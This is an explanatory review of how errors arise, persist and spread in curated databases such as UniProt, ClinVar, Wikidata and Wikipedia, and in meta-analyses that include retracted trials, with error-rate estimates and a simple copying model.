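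$$E = \left|\frac{M - B}{m}\right|$$

The estimated error rate for claims made without sequence similarity was 18% or 13%, depending on whether *M* was estimated as 0.882 or 0.851 (*B* = 0.758, *m* = −0.706). For claims based on similarity, the estimated error rate was 49% (*B* = 0.305, *m* = −0.282, *M* ≈ 0.442). The estimated rate for all curated claims together was 28–30%.

These figures depend heavily on *M*, which nobody can observe. For one of the two estimates, the researchers assumed that any proteins sharing at least one term would agree completely if there were no errors. For the other, they assumed that UniProt's curated records contained no errors. The result also changed with how similar they required two sequences to be before comparing them.

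Extending the line backwards may also overstate the error rate. An added error does no damage if it replaces a term that was already wrong, so the line is flatter than it would be in a clean database. If errors fall at random and a wrong term never matches, then $B = M(1 - E)$, and the same measurements give error rates of about 31% for claims based on similarity and 11–14% for the others. The rate for similarity-based claims is still more than twice as high.

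Jones and colleagues also counted more things as errors than Keseler's checkers did. They accepted only exact matches as agreement, so a missing or overly general term could add to the error rate. They wanted to measure how many errors came from earlier records, but the database did not show which claim a curator had relied on when comparing two proteins.

### Testing enzyme records against laboratory evidence

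In *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues tested individual claims about enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Enzymes that carry out the same reaction in the same way form a family, and related families form a superfamily. Members of a superfamily look alike and share some chemistry but can carry out different reactions.

The researchers chose 37 families from six superfamilies. Laboratory work had already established which parts of these enzymes were essential to the reaction. They then collected 7,255 records that assigned a protein to one of these families, from four databases:

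- Swiss-Prot, UniProt's curated section
- TrEMBL, UniProt's automatic section
- NR, an archive of sequences that researchers submit to GenBank
- KEGG, a database of the chemical pathways in cells

To pass, a protein had to match the sequence patterns of its superfamily and family, contain the essential parts, and score high enough on a statistical model of the family.

In Swiss-Prot the error rate was close to zero for most families, though a few had quite high rates. In the other three databases it averaged between 5% and 63%, depending on the superfamily. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the records in at least one database were wrong.

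The test did well when checked. The researchers searched the literature on 1,155 proteins they had marked as wrongly labelled and found evidence against their verdict for only six. When other laboratories later studied 27 of the proteins, the results agreed with the test for 26. But the error rates do not apply to proteins in general, because members of enzyme superfamilies are so alike that they are unusually hard to label. The researchers also disregarded words such as "predicted" and "likely", so a cautious wrong guess counted as an error just as a confident one did. The records date from around 2005, so the rates do not describe the same databases today.

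In NR, 85% of the errors were claims more specific than the evidence allowed. Typically, a protein clearly belonged to a superfamily, but its record listed the reaction of one family within it. This is like recognising that a program is a library for web requests and recording that it has axios's default timeout.

Some labels became too specific when databases copied them without their context. Pfam, a database of protein building blocks, uses the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for a part that many enzymes share. Other databases copied the name without the word "domain" or a link to Pfam. The copied name looked like that of a single enzyme that carries out both reactions, but no such enzyme exists in that superfamily. Schnoes and colleagues did not include this mistake in their error rates because their test did not cover it.

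The error rate in NR also rose over time. Almost none of the records submitted for these families in 1993 were wrong, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. The number of wrong records rose too, but the growth of the archive does not explain the higher error rate.

The researchers rechecked a random 111 of the 1,112 wrong records in NR and found that 96% still had the same label. Three had the right one, and one no longer had a label. Only the researchers who submitted a record to NR can change it. Even when someone does correct a record, the correction seldom reaches its copies, because the copies don't show where they came from. For example, NR and Swiss-Prot still called a soybean protein glyoxalase I after a published experiment had shown that it was a different enzyme and had identified the true glyoxalase I.

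### Why 1.6% and 49% can both be right

Keseler and colleagues tested whether a source supported each claim, while Jones and colleagues tried to estimate how many claims were true. The difference matters when the source itself is wrong. *Merging and scoring molecular interactions utilising existing community standards* describes a set of about 700 protein interactions that the database IntAct accepted. After publication, the researchers who had produced the data discovered that a data-handling mistake had scrambled a third of them. Checking for support would have missed the error, because the scrambled records matched what the paper reported. But other evidence in the database rarely confirmed those records, and they received low confidence scores.

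The four errors from the axios example would count differently in an audit of support like Keseler's and an audit of truth like Schnoes's:

| Error | Audit of support | Audit of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Support error | Counts, unless another source supports the claim | Counts only if the claim is false |
| Source error | Does not count | Counts |
| Wrong citation for a true claim | Left out of the final count | Does not count |
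| Outdated claim | Does not count if the cited source contains it | Counts if the auditor uses current evidence |

Curators also derived the claims in different ways. They took Keseler's 633 facts from papers about the gene in question, whereas the 49% is for claims in which a curator inferred one protein's function from another's. Such an inference can be wrong even when the source is right about the protein it describes.

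In Jones and colleagues' study, the error rate was 13–18% for records made without sequence similarity and 49% for those made with it. The researchers used one method for both groups, so this comparison is a better guide to the effect of inferring from similarity than the gap between 1.6% and 13–18%, where the databases, definitions of an error and methods all differed.

Error estimates can differ widely even for a single database. Schnoes and colleagues found almost no errors in Swiss-Prot for most of the enzyme families they tested. Artamonova and colleagues had earlier estimated an error rate of 33–43% for the same database, according to Jones and colleagues. That estimate covered five types of annotation, while Schnoes and colleagues tested only whether proteins belonged to particular enzyme families.

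### How good Wikidata's references are

Most statements in Wikidata have a reference. Amaral and colleagues found that 77% of statements in a random fifth of the database had at least one in April 2020. *RQSS*, a 2024 paper on a system for scoring references, puts the share at more than 73%. These figures don't measure how well editors follow the referencing rules, because some statements need no reference and some references don't meet the standard. For example, one reference that only noted an import from the Cebuano-language Wikipedia appeared on more than 700,000 statements.

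Amaral and colleagues assessed the quality of 2,310 references, 385 in each of six languages. Where a source offered machine-readable data, a script compared the data with the statement the source was cited for. Paid workers judged most of the other references, with five people rating each one.

| Quality | What it means | Share of references |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The source contains the statement | 91.7% |
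| Authoritative | The type of author and publisher meets Wikipedia's standards | 67.0% |
| Easy to navigate | The top two of five levels | 78.4% |

The researchers sampled only references with a working web address, and about 13% of the addresses they had found did not work. If broken links counted as failures, the share of relevant references would be about 80%. None of the three ratings measures whether the statement is true.

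The share of references classed as authoritative ranged from 95% in Dutch to about 43% in Swedish, where most references came from projects of Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia and Wikidata. References to Wikipedia pages were the most likely to contain the statement they were cited for (98%), but the researchers classed them as not authoritative because anyone can edit them. Direct links to other websites contained the statement in 90% of cases, compared with 26% for references that named a source, such as a database, without linking to a particular page. The low figure may reflect difficulty finding the right page more than a problem with the source itself.

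*RQSS* gives Wikidata's references an average score of 0.58 out of 1. The score combines 34 automatic measures, including whether links use a secure connection and whether the data follow the right format, so it does not mean that 58% of references support their statements.

### Wikipedia's citations and text written by AI

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), Walden, Ricci and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check Wikipedia on a much larger scale. The model split the sentences of 1,485 English biographies into single claims, then compared about 100,000 claims from the main text with their cited sources. In the part of the data they analysed, the sources did not support 26.5% of the claims. The summary at the start of a Wikipedia article should contain only what the main text covers, but the main text did not support 19.3% of the summary claims. Many of these unsupported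 claims were dates and places of birth or death.

Claims counted in the 26.5% may still be true, and may even have a source. The researchers could use only sources that were free to read online, so a claim from a printed book could fail if the sentence also cited a web page. Wikipedia editors also sometimes put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, which a check of single sentences can miss. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) found that in Wikipedia's best articles, the typical share of sentences with their own citation was between 40% and 57% in four languages and 23% in German, where editors often list their sources at the end.

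The model's ratings matched people's about as well as people's ratings matched each other, but that is a modest standard. When three of the researchers rated 160 claims in pairs, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.65 when they added the model's ratings. Each error that Keseler's checkers reported was reviewed individually, which nobody could do for 100,000 claims.

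Text written by AI can fail this kind of check far more often. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, describes checking 178 articles by people in its courses. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, had flagged these articles from a total of 3,078. About half the organisation's staff spent a month in summer 2025 checking them. Wiki Education reports that more than two-thirds of the flagged articles contained sentences whose cited source was real and looked relevant but did not include the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. The staff did not report a matching check of unflagged articles, so it is unclear how much worse the AI-written text was.

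Language models answering research questions also cite real papers that do not fully support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models gave in answers to unsolved questions in biomedicine. All the cited papers existed. A language model acting as judge rated 37.4% of the citations as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as the wrong paper. A different judge rated 10.6% as the wrong paper. Wrong citations had no detectable link to whether the rest of the answer was based on evidence, so an agent that discarded every claim with a bad citation could lose good claims.

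### Whether requiring references reduces errors

None of these studies tests whether requiring references makes claims more accurate. The Keseler, Amaral and Walden studies examined only claims that already had references, so they offer no comparison with unreferenced claims. Swiss-Prot had far fewer errors than TrEMBL, but its curators also review each entry and concentrate on well-studied proteins, so we can't tell how much of the difference, if any, is due to references.

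Wiki Education's later report, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), comes closest to a test. When Pangram flags a passage, staff remove it from the live article and ask the author to quote the source paragraph that supports each claim. If the author can, the text is allowed back. The share of student writing that Pangram flags peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10% after Wiki Education began stepping in that autumn.

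The fall is encouraging, but Wiki Education also introduced training, warnings and advice against pasting in chatbot text during the same period. It measured how much text Pangram flagged, not how many claims were wrong, and it has no good way of telling how much AI-written text Pangram misses. A proper test would randomly assign some editors to quote their sources, then check the claims of both groups. It would have to check whether each claim is true as well as whether the source supports it, because an editor can accurately quote a source that is wrong.

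## Records followed over time: how disputed and outdated claims get corrected

Schnoes and colleagues found that nearly all the wrong enzyme labels they had identified were still in place in an archive where only the original submitter can change a record. ClinVar and Wikidata offer more ways to correct a claim, and researchers can compare archived copies of each database to see how often people use these options.

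### How often submitters revise their own claims

Harrison and Rehm (2019), in *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?*, followed 571,850 classifications that laboratories and other groups sent to ClinVar between January 2016 and July 2019. The submitters had changed 4,501 of them (0.79%) by the end of that period. Of these changes, 91.9% were towards more certainty, and only 19 crossed between the benign and pathogenic sides.

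| Original classification | Number submitted | Share the submitter changed | Most common change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 63,658 | 0.17% | To likely pathogenic |
| Likely pathogenic | 36,808 | 2.16% | To pathogenic |
| Uncertain significance | 272,581 | 0.95% | To likely benign |
| Likely benign | 140,779 | 0.71% | To benign |
| Benign | 58,024 | 0.03% | To likely benign |

The 0.79% is not a yearly rate, because a classification from June 2019 had only weeks in which to change. It also leaves out changes that laboratories made in their own files but never sent to ClinVar.

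Harrison and Rehm wanted to know whether the weaker label "likely pathogenic" means what it is supposed to mean. Professional guidelines from 2015 define it as more than 90% certainty that a variant causes disease. Of the 796 "likely pathogenic" classifications that changed, 625 became "pathogenic", six became "benign" or "likely benign", and 165 became "uncertain". Without the uncertain ones, 99.1% (625 of 631) moved to "pathogenic". For a more pessimistic estimate, the researchers assumed that the 165 would eventually split as other uncertain variants had, with 25.4% going to the pathogenic side:

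$$\frac{625 + 0.254 \times 165}{796} \approx 83.8\%$$

They call this a worst case, because a variant that once looked likely to cause disease probably has a better chance of proving pathogenic than a typical uncertain one. The label therefore seems roughly right for the variants that were reclassified. The other 97.8% had not been reclassified and may be different.

Some laboratories also divide "uncertain" into three grades. *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* tracked how often variants in each grade were reclassified. According to the pathology magazine CAP Today, variants in the grade closest to "pathogenic" were reclassified most often, at 10.2%, while fewer than 1% of variants that started as benign or pathogenic were reclassified. A graded label can therefore help a curator decide which claims to recheck first.

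### Testing ClinVar on healthy adults

Sharo and colleagues found a way to measure accuracy over time without judging every variant. They searched the genomes of 2,504 adults in the 1000 Genomes Project, all healthy enough to sign a consent form, for variants listed as causes of 48 inherited metabolic disorders. California screens newborns for these disorders, many of which cause disability or death in childhood if untreated. About one baby in 3,200 has one of them, so even 2,504 randomly chosen newborns should include fewer than one case on average. If an adult in the project has a combination of variants that a database lists as causing such a disorder, the listing is probably wrong.

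By this test, ClinVar's listings implied eight affected adults in 2014, nine in 2015 and one in 2020. The number per 1,000 variants listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic fell 97%, from 7.3 to 0.22. The 2020 case may not be an error, because the disorder can begin in middle age.

The test finds only false alarms, so it would miss a harmful variant listed as benign. Newborn screening has also made these disorders unusually well studied. Most of the improvement came between 2016 and 2018, after the new guidelines and around the time that large collections of genomes became available, which let laboratories see when a variant was too common to cause a rare disease.

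Sharo and colleagues ran the same test on the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), a commercial database whose staff collect disease-causing variants from published papers. Its listings implied 126 affected adults in 2014 and 157 in 2020. That last figure amounts to 25 per 1,000 listed variants, about 100 times ClinVar's rate. HGMD's staff had also corrected much less, moving 0.7% of their disease-causing variants towards weaker evidence, compared with 8% in ClinVar.

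Besides their correction rates, the two databases differ in what they record. HGMD includes doubtful variants by policy, with a question mark in the label, and doesn't record findings that a variant is benign. But when the researchers removed variants that are common in any large population group, the databases had similar false-alarm rates in 2014 and diverged only later. This is consistent with correction causing much of the difference, although better new submissions to ClinVar probably helped too.

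### Old submissions that keep a conflict open

The original submitters made very few of ClinVar's corrections. Ten of the eleven variants that produced false alarms in Sharo and colleagues' test had lost their pathogenic status by December 2020, nearly always because another submitter had classified them differently.

One of the ten is a variant in the gene MMAB. A partly automated import added it to ClinVar as pathogenic in 2016, citing papers from 2002 and 2006. The papers described two patients with a severe metabolic disorder who both carried this variant and the same two others, and reported that healthy controls did not carry this one. Later data showed that about 1% of copies of the gene in people of African ancestry carry the variant. If two copies caused the disorder, about one in 10,000 people in that group would have it (0.01 × 0.01). The disorder actually occurs in fewer than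 one in 50,000 births, and it is no more common in people of African ancestry. One laboratory then classified the variant as uncertain, and two classified it as benign.

Eight of the ten variants ended up as "conflicting", which is better than a false "pathogenic" but not always accurate. A variant in the gene ASS1, for example, had five recent submissions of "benign" or "likely benign" and one from 2017 of "uncertain". ClinVar's star rule ranks all six equally, so the conflict remains until the 2017 submitter revises or withdraws its claim, or an expert panel classifies the variant. Sharo and colleagues call such leftovers "zombie" classifications.

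Several studies suggest that about half of conflicts come from old or faulty records:

- *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories* examined 30 conflicts in two genes linked to breast cancer. Seven came from entries that the laboratory had already revised in its own files, two from submission errors, and four probably from entries older than key evidence. The other 17 appeared to be real differences of judgement.
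- In *BRCA1 Norway*, hospital laboratories disagreed on 38 of 126 variants. Rechecking reduced this to 18, and a series of meetings reduced it to 13.
- Harrison (2017), in *Resolving Variant Interpretation Differences in ClinVar between 43 Clinical Laboratories*, cites earlier work with four laboratories in which updating or reassessing entries resolved 53% of the differences.

Since September 2023, NCBI, the US centre that maintains ClinVar, has been able to flag doubtful records without the submitter's consent and so leave them out of ClinVar's summaries (*ClinVar partners with ClinGen*, 2023). A ClinGen curator identifies a doubtful submission and gives a reason. ClinVar's staff then email the submitter, who has 60 days to update the submission. If the submitter doesn't, the staff flag the record. A flag applies to one version of a record, so a later update removes it (NCBI, *Curation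 in ClinVar*).

According to *ClinGen Curation of ClinVar*, curators reviewed more than 11,000 records in the project's first year and flagged 4,020 submissions on 3,285 variants, which resolved 82% of the conflicts involved. Submitters questioned only 22 flags, six of which were then lifted. They eventually updated 29% of the flagged records. Submitters in Harrison and Rehm's study changed only 0.79% of records, but the two groups of records are not comparable because curators had chosen the flagged ones for looking wrong. Most submitters of flagged records had not updated them even after receiving an email with the reason, so a system that relied on submitters alone would have kept most of the errors.

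Flagging a disagreement does not help when both sides have considered the same limited evidence. *Addressing discordant classifications of MLH1, MSH2, and MSH6* (Lopez, 2026) reviewed disputed variants in three genes linked to digestive cancers. For 144 of them, some laboratories had chosen "pathogenic" or "likely pathogenic" and others had chosen "uncertain". After the review, 78 were classified as uncertain and 66 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Lopez had selected variants whose classifications seemed likely to change, but most of the laboratories had little new information.

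ClinVar also keeps receiving new uncertain claims. *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* compared the database's records on 24 genes in March 2022 and March 2024. The number of variants grew by 52%, while the share classified as uncertain barely changed, from 77.4% to 77.1%.

### Deprecated and removed statements in Wikidata

Wikidata's editors can change each other's statements, so corrections don't have to wait for the original contributor. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) found 10,040,256 statements that editors had deprecated in the January 2021 version, a little under 1% of the total. About 90% of them used five properties. Four were astronomical measurements, such as a star's motion or its distance from Earth. The fifth was "instance of", which gives an item's type, and the deprecated examples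 mostly classified objects in the sky as stars, galaxies or sources of infrared light.

Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the choice between deprecating and deleting a statement depends largely on the subject and the people who edit it, so astronomy's deprecated statements don't show that it has most of Wikidata's errors. Editors seldom use deprecation in most other subjects, so a lack of deprecated values there doesn't mean that nobody has found a mistake.

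To study deletions, the researchers compared 311 weekly copies of the database, starting in October 2014. They found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and not restored. Much of this was tidying:

- About 28% of the removed statements involved an item that editors had merged with a duplicate.
- Of the removed dates, 61.5% gave way to the same date in a different format.
- Many changes to text were matters of style, such as adding the full stop in "Pamela C. Rasmussen".

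Other removals fixed mistakes. Wikidata's community sets rules for which kinds of item can have a given property. For example, an occupation normally belongs to a person or a fictional character. Among removed statements subject to a mandatory rule of this type, 33% broke it, compared with 0.08% of the statements still in the database. Editors also corrected about 444,000 statements that classified a single example as a subclass. One such statement treated Chemical Markup Language as a class of markup languages, when it is a single language.

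Like EcoCyc's checking programs, these rules miss false claims that look normal, so the removals say little about how well editors find those.

### Claims that were wrong, have expired or are still in dispute

A claim can be corrected because it was always wrong, because it was once true but is now outdated, or because people now disagree about it. These cases need different records, but databases often record them the same way.

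Wikidata's guidance is to deprecate errors and give expired values an end date. Shenoy and colleagues, however, describe deprecation as covering both claims that turned out to be wrong and those that a newer statement has replaced. Their example is the statement that Pluto is a planet, which editors deprecated because Pluto's status changed in 2006. The statement was correct under the old definition, but it has the same rank as a plain mistake. The researchers count every deprecated statement as low quality. That makes sense for a program that needs current facts, but the count would be misleading as an error rate.

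The timeout claims from the Stack Overflow thread show how mislabeling a claim can mislead developers. "Node.js servers cut off a request after two minutes" was true until version 13. If an agent marks it as wrong, a developer who still runs version 12 loses a correct answer. "Axios times out after two minutes by default" was never true. If the agent marks it as expired, a developer with an old copy of axios may conclude that the limit applies. If the agent deprecates one side of an unresolved dispute, it hides evidence that might have settled it.

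ClinVar uses the heading "conflicting" both for the ASS1 variant, where one old submission differs from five newer ones, and for variants on which experts still disagree. A doctor who reads only the heading can't tell whether to look for a more recent submission or wait for more research.

Reclassification counts have a similar problem. A laboratory may change a claim because it misread the evidence or because better evidence has appeared, and Harrison and Rehm note that their data do not separate the two. *The ten year evolution of Sherloc*, a paper on the points system that one testing laboratory uses to classify variants, gives an idea of how much better evidence matters. The laboratory later reclassified 3,834 uncertain variants, and 73% of these changes relied on kinds of evidence that the system did not include when the variants were first classified. "Uncertain" had been a fair description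 of the evidence at the time, so counting these changes as corrected errors would overstate the laboratory's mistakes.

### Few errors, or few people looking

The share of claims that curators change is the share they recheck multiplied by the share of rechecked claims that they decide to change. A low result can come from either number. Hahn, Mighton and colleagues, in *Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting*, report both for 8,075 variants found in patients in Ontario between 2012 and 2022. The laboratory reassessed 23.7% of the variants and changed 30.2% of those:

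$$0.237 \times 0.302 \approx 0.072$$

The laboratory had not rechecked about three-quarters of the classifications, so the final 7.2% does not mean that nearly 93% survived a check. The 30.2% may not apply to the unchecked classifications, because laboratories often recheck variants that they have some reason to revisit. *Reinterpretation, reclassification, and its downstream effects* found that Dutch laboratories did not routinely review old classifications and mainly did so when a doctor or patient asked, or when the same variant turned up in someone new.

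Thummala, Sudhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *Variant reclassification and recontact research*, compared results from 54 studies of how genetic variants are reclassified and how patients hear about it. When researchers deliberately rechecked old classifications, they changed 31% on average. In routine practice the average was 20%, and in studies of ClinVar's records the rate ranged from under 0.1% to 6.4%. The averages give small and large studies equal weight, and many of the deliberate rechecks covered only uncertain variants, which change most often. The gap therefore overstates the effect of deliberate rechecking, but it is still too large for ClinVar's low rate to be good evidence that few of its records need changing.

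Even confident claims can look more stable than they are. *Prevalence of variant reclassification following hereditary cancer genetic testing* covers tests on 1.45 million people and reports that only 0.7% of variants first classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic moved to a different clinical category. But *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions* cites a study of inherited heart-rhythm disorders in which 71.2% of such classifications from 2010 became "uncertain" when researchers applied updated guidelines in 2020. Cancer genes are better understood, which probably explains part of the difference. The heart variants also kept their old labels until researchers reassessed them under the new guidelines.

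Attention is also uneven within ClinVar. Sharo and colleagues found that variants most common in people of European ancestry moved towards "uncertain" or "conflicting" about twice as often as those most common in people of African, East Asian or Latino ancestry. They suggest this is because more laboratories submit classifications of the European variants. If so, variants most common in the other groups are corrected less often because fewer laboratories have assessed them, and patients from those groups are more likely to receive a result that nobody has challenged.

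A falling correction rate is just as hard to interpret. Outright reversals under Sherloc fell from 0.45% of classifications in an early version to 0.011% in the latest. The laboratory attributes this to better accuracy and may be right, but classifications from the latest version have had much less time to be overturned. A database could tell these explanations apart by recording the date of every recheck, including those that changed nothing.

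Corrections to a database do not always reach the people they affect. *Imprecision medicine* compared the health records of 5,158 patients with ClinVar and found that at least 1.6% of the classifications in use were out of date. In 26 cases the laboratory had corrected its entry in ClinVar, but nobody had told the patient.

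## Models and tracing studies: how errors spread from record to record

The ClinVar corrections that never reached patients' health records and the enzyme labels that stayed wrong in copied protein records are examples of a general problem. Researchers have built mathematical models of how errors spread by copying, and have traced particular errors from record to record. In 2026, one group measured this spread in a store that an AI agent reads and writes.

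### The percolation model

*Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) models how errors spread when databases describe new proteins by copying the descriptions of similar ones. The group's 2002 model covered a single simple database, while the 2005 version covers databases arranged in levels.

A copied description can be wrong because the two proteins may do different jobs despite their similarity, or because the original description may already be wrong. In the model, the database also doesn't record which descriptions are copies, so later descriptions can be copies of copies and form chains of errors. Under these assumptions, the quality of the database declines as it grows, even if everyone works as carefully as before.

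Schnoes and colleagues found a rise in wrong enzyme labels in the NR archive, which fits this prediction. It doesn't confirm the model, because a shift towards less careful automatic labelling would produce the same trend.

### How copying multiplies a small error rate

A simplified calculation, which is not Gilks's own model, illustrates how large the effect can be. Suppose a share *c* of new entries are copies of randomly chosen existing entries, and curators write the rest from sources. Curators make an error with probability *b* when they read a source, and copying adds a new error with probability *p*.

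If a share *e* of the existing entries is wrong, a copy is wrong with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. The first term covers errors in the original, and the second covers correct originals that the copying spoils. In the long run, new entries are wrong as often as existing ones:

$$e = (1-c)b + c\,[e + (1-e)p]$$

Solving for *e* gives

$$e = \frac{(1-c)b + cp}{1 - c + cp}$$

The table uses *b* = 1.6%, the error rate from Keseler's audit, and assumes *p* = 5%.

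| Share of new entries copied (*c*) | Average number of copying steps behind an entry | Long-run error rate (*e*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 18.0% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 32.1% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 49.5% |

The error rate rises so steeply because more copying makes the chains longer. The average number of copying steps between an entry and the source that someone read is *c*/(1 − *c*). When *c* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of copies less than doubles, but the average chain becomes nine times as long. Each step has a 5% chance of making a correct claim wrong, and the calculation doesn't include any corrections.

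With *c* = 0.9, eliminating curators' misreadings of sources would lower the long-run error rate only from 32.1% to 31.0%, while reducing the copying error rate from 5% to 1% would lower it to 9.7%. If copying added no errors, the long-run rate would stay at 1.6% however much copying there was.

Recording which entries are copies would also help, because later entries could then copy only from those that someone had written from a source. No chain would be longer than one step, and the error rate would be

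$$e = b + c(1-b)p$$

With *c* = 0.9 this is about 6.0%, even though the amount of copying and the errors per copy are the same as before.

A growing database can take a long time to reach its long-run error rate because old entries stay in it. If the error rate starts at 1.6% and 90% of new entries are copies, it reaches about 10% when the database is ten times its original size and 16% at a hundred times. An early audit could therefore find a low error rate even though about a third of entries will eventually be wrong if people keep adding them the same way.

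The calculation leaves out corrections, which would lower these rates. It also treats every entry as equally likely to be copied, but an error in a popular entry would spread further.

### Following a misspelling

A rare misspelling makes it easier to distinguish copied errors from mistakes that people made independently. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries described as "putaitve" instead of "putative", the usual word for a function that nobody has confirmed. Of these, 62 belonged to eight families of similar proteins, as one would expect if programs had copied the description from each protein to its relatives. Six of the families came from one genome project, so much of the copying may have happened inside that project.

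Seven years later, the misspelling was still in 83 records in GenBank, the public archive of genetic sequences, and 46 in RefSeq, a database that re-annotates selected GenBank sequences. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), who report these counts in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, note that many of the early entries had been corrected by then. Those corrections had not removed the misspelling from the other records.

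A misspelling such as "putaitve" is unlikely to mislead anyone, but the same kind of copying can spread false claims. Promponas and colleagues traced one such claim to a fungus entry released in May 2010. The entry describes a single protein that combines part of a nuclear pore protein (the pore is the gateway into a cell's nucleus) with part of an enzyme called aconitase. The researchers found no evidence that the two parts belong together and blame an error in assembling the sequence. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four entries for nuclear pore proteins in other fungi appeared with "aconitase" in their descriptions, although those proteins don't resemble aconitase.

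The two cases show that copying happens, but not how often. Promponas and colleagues point out that researchers can rarely trace an error to its source, and a misspelling is unusually easy to spot.

### Copies that outlast the original

A broader method is to search for whole sentences that appear in more than one record. In *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?*, Bell, Collison and Lord (2013) used repeated sentences in UniProt to infer where text had come from. Bell and Lord (2017) extended the search to other databases in *On patterns and re-use in bioinformatics databases*. TrEMBL, UniProt's automatic section, had only 8,131 different sentences among more than 20 million. Even in the curated Swiss-Prot, about 91% of sentences appeared more than once.

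Bell and Lord looked for a pattern they call "missing origin", in which a sentence appears in one entry, spreads to a second, and then disappears from the first but not the second. Of the roughly 101,000 different sentences that InterPro, a database of protein families, had over its lifetime, 2,689 fit this pattern. One sentence appeared in a smaller database called PRINTS in about 1999 and in InterPro in 2000. It spread to a second InterPro entry in 2008 and disappeared from PRINTS around that time. A curator looking only at InterPro would have had no reason to doubt the sentence.

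Curators may delete a true sentence because it is badly worded or no longer needed, so a missing origin is a reason to check the copy but doesn't prove that the copy is wrong. The search also finds only exact matches, so it would miss reworded copies.

Where recorded links exist, they are a better way to trace copies. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found that 73% had structured information about where their annotations came from. Of those, about 10% relied on a source record that was no longer active because it had been removed or merged with another. They consider this an underestimate of how often changes fail to reach dependent records, since they counted only the most extreme kind of change. However, a claim copied from an inactive source may still be correct, for example if the source was merged because it duplicated another record.

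The databases pass on some updates automatically. When one record is generated from another within the same group of databases, a change to the source record normally reaches the generated one in the same release. Borrowed descriptions often have no link to their source that would update them this way.

Goudey and colleagues also measured how far some claims were from laboratory evidence. They compared each of 10.6 million bacterial proteins with the nearest protein that had the same enzyme label and experimental support for it. About two million (19%) matched in less than 35% of their sequence, which makes the copied labels doubtful. The programs that assign such labels often calculate a confidence score, but the databases usually discard it, so the next program cannot treat weak guesses differently from strong ones.

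The researchers propose treating records from all the databases as a network, with links for copying and for similarity. A checking program could then look for a record that disagrees with its neighbours, or compare it with another database's separate curation. The first method works best when errors are rare, because if a wrong label has already spread to most of the similar records, the program will flag the correct label as the error.

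### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Medical papers cite their sources, so researchers can trace a faulty result without relying on matching text. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of several trials into one estimate, and guideline writers rely on these estimates when recommending treatments. If a journal retracts a trial, researchers need to remove it from any meta-analysis that included it and recalculate the estimate.

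Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, did these recalculations on a large scale in a project called VITALITY. They searched for reviews that had used data from 1,330 retracted trials and found that 312 of the trials had contributed to 4,095 meta-analyses in 847 reviews. They reproduced 3,902 of the original results exactly, then recalculated them without the retracted trials.

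| Effect of removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the result changed | 8.4% | 6.8–10.1% |
| Statistical significance changed | 16.0% | 14.2–17.9% |
| Both changed | 3.9% | 2.5–5.2% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% | 13.5–17.9% |

These percentages are adjusted for the many meta-analyses that shared a review or a retracted trial. Without that adjustment, the direction changed in 392 meta-analyses (10.0%) and the significance in 692 (17.7%). The effect was larger in meta-analyses with fewer trials. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted.

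The percentages measure how much the results depended on the retracted trials, not how many results were false. About 29% of these retractions did not involve a problem with the data. Removing a sound trial can also make a result lose statistical significance, because less data remains. The study did not remove sound trials for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 16.0% is due to the loss of data alone.

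Xu and colleagues then followed the worst-affected results into guidelines. In 218 meta-analyses from 68 reviews, removing the retracted trials reversed the direction in a way that would largely change the conclusion. The researchers found 157 guideline documents that drew on those reviews. Not all 157 gave bad advice because of it, as one review of drugs for nausea after surgery illustrates:

- *Preventing nausea.* With all 19 trials, patients given droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick than those given granisetron. Only three trials remained after the retracted ones were removed, and they showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline that cited the review did not use this result.
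- *Side effects.* All eight trials in the comparison of dizziness between droperidol and a placebo had been retracted, so removing them left no evidence. The same guideline cited "valid meta-analyses" as support for the safety of anti-nausea drugs.

The paper's average of about three reviews for each retracted trial also needs care, because it divides the 847 reviews by the 312 trials that reached any of them and leaves out the 1,018 that reached none.

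### Why the reviews stayed uncorrected

Of the 847 reviews, 38.3% came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted, and many of their authors could have found the retraction by checking before publication. The other reviews came out before any of their trials had been retracted, so only a later recheck could have found the problem. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites research in which more than 94% of citations to already retracted biomedical papers did not mention the retraction.

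*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of reviews that are ever corrected at only 5%. The French medical journal Prescrire reports a higher rate in leading journals, where 11 of 61 reviews that included a retracted study had been corrected or retracted.

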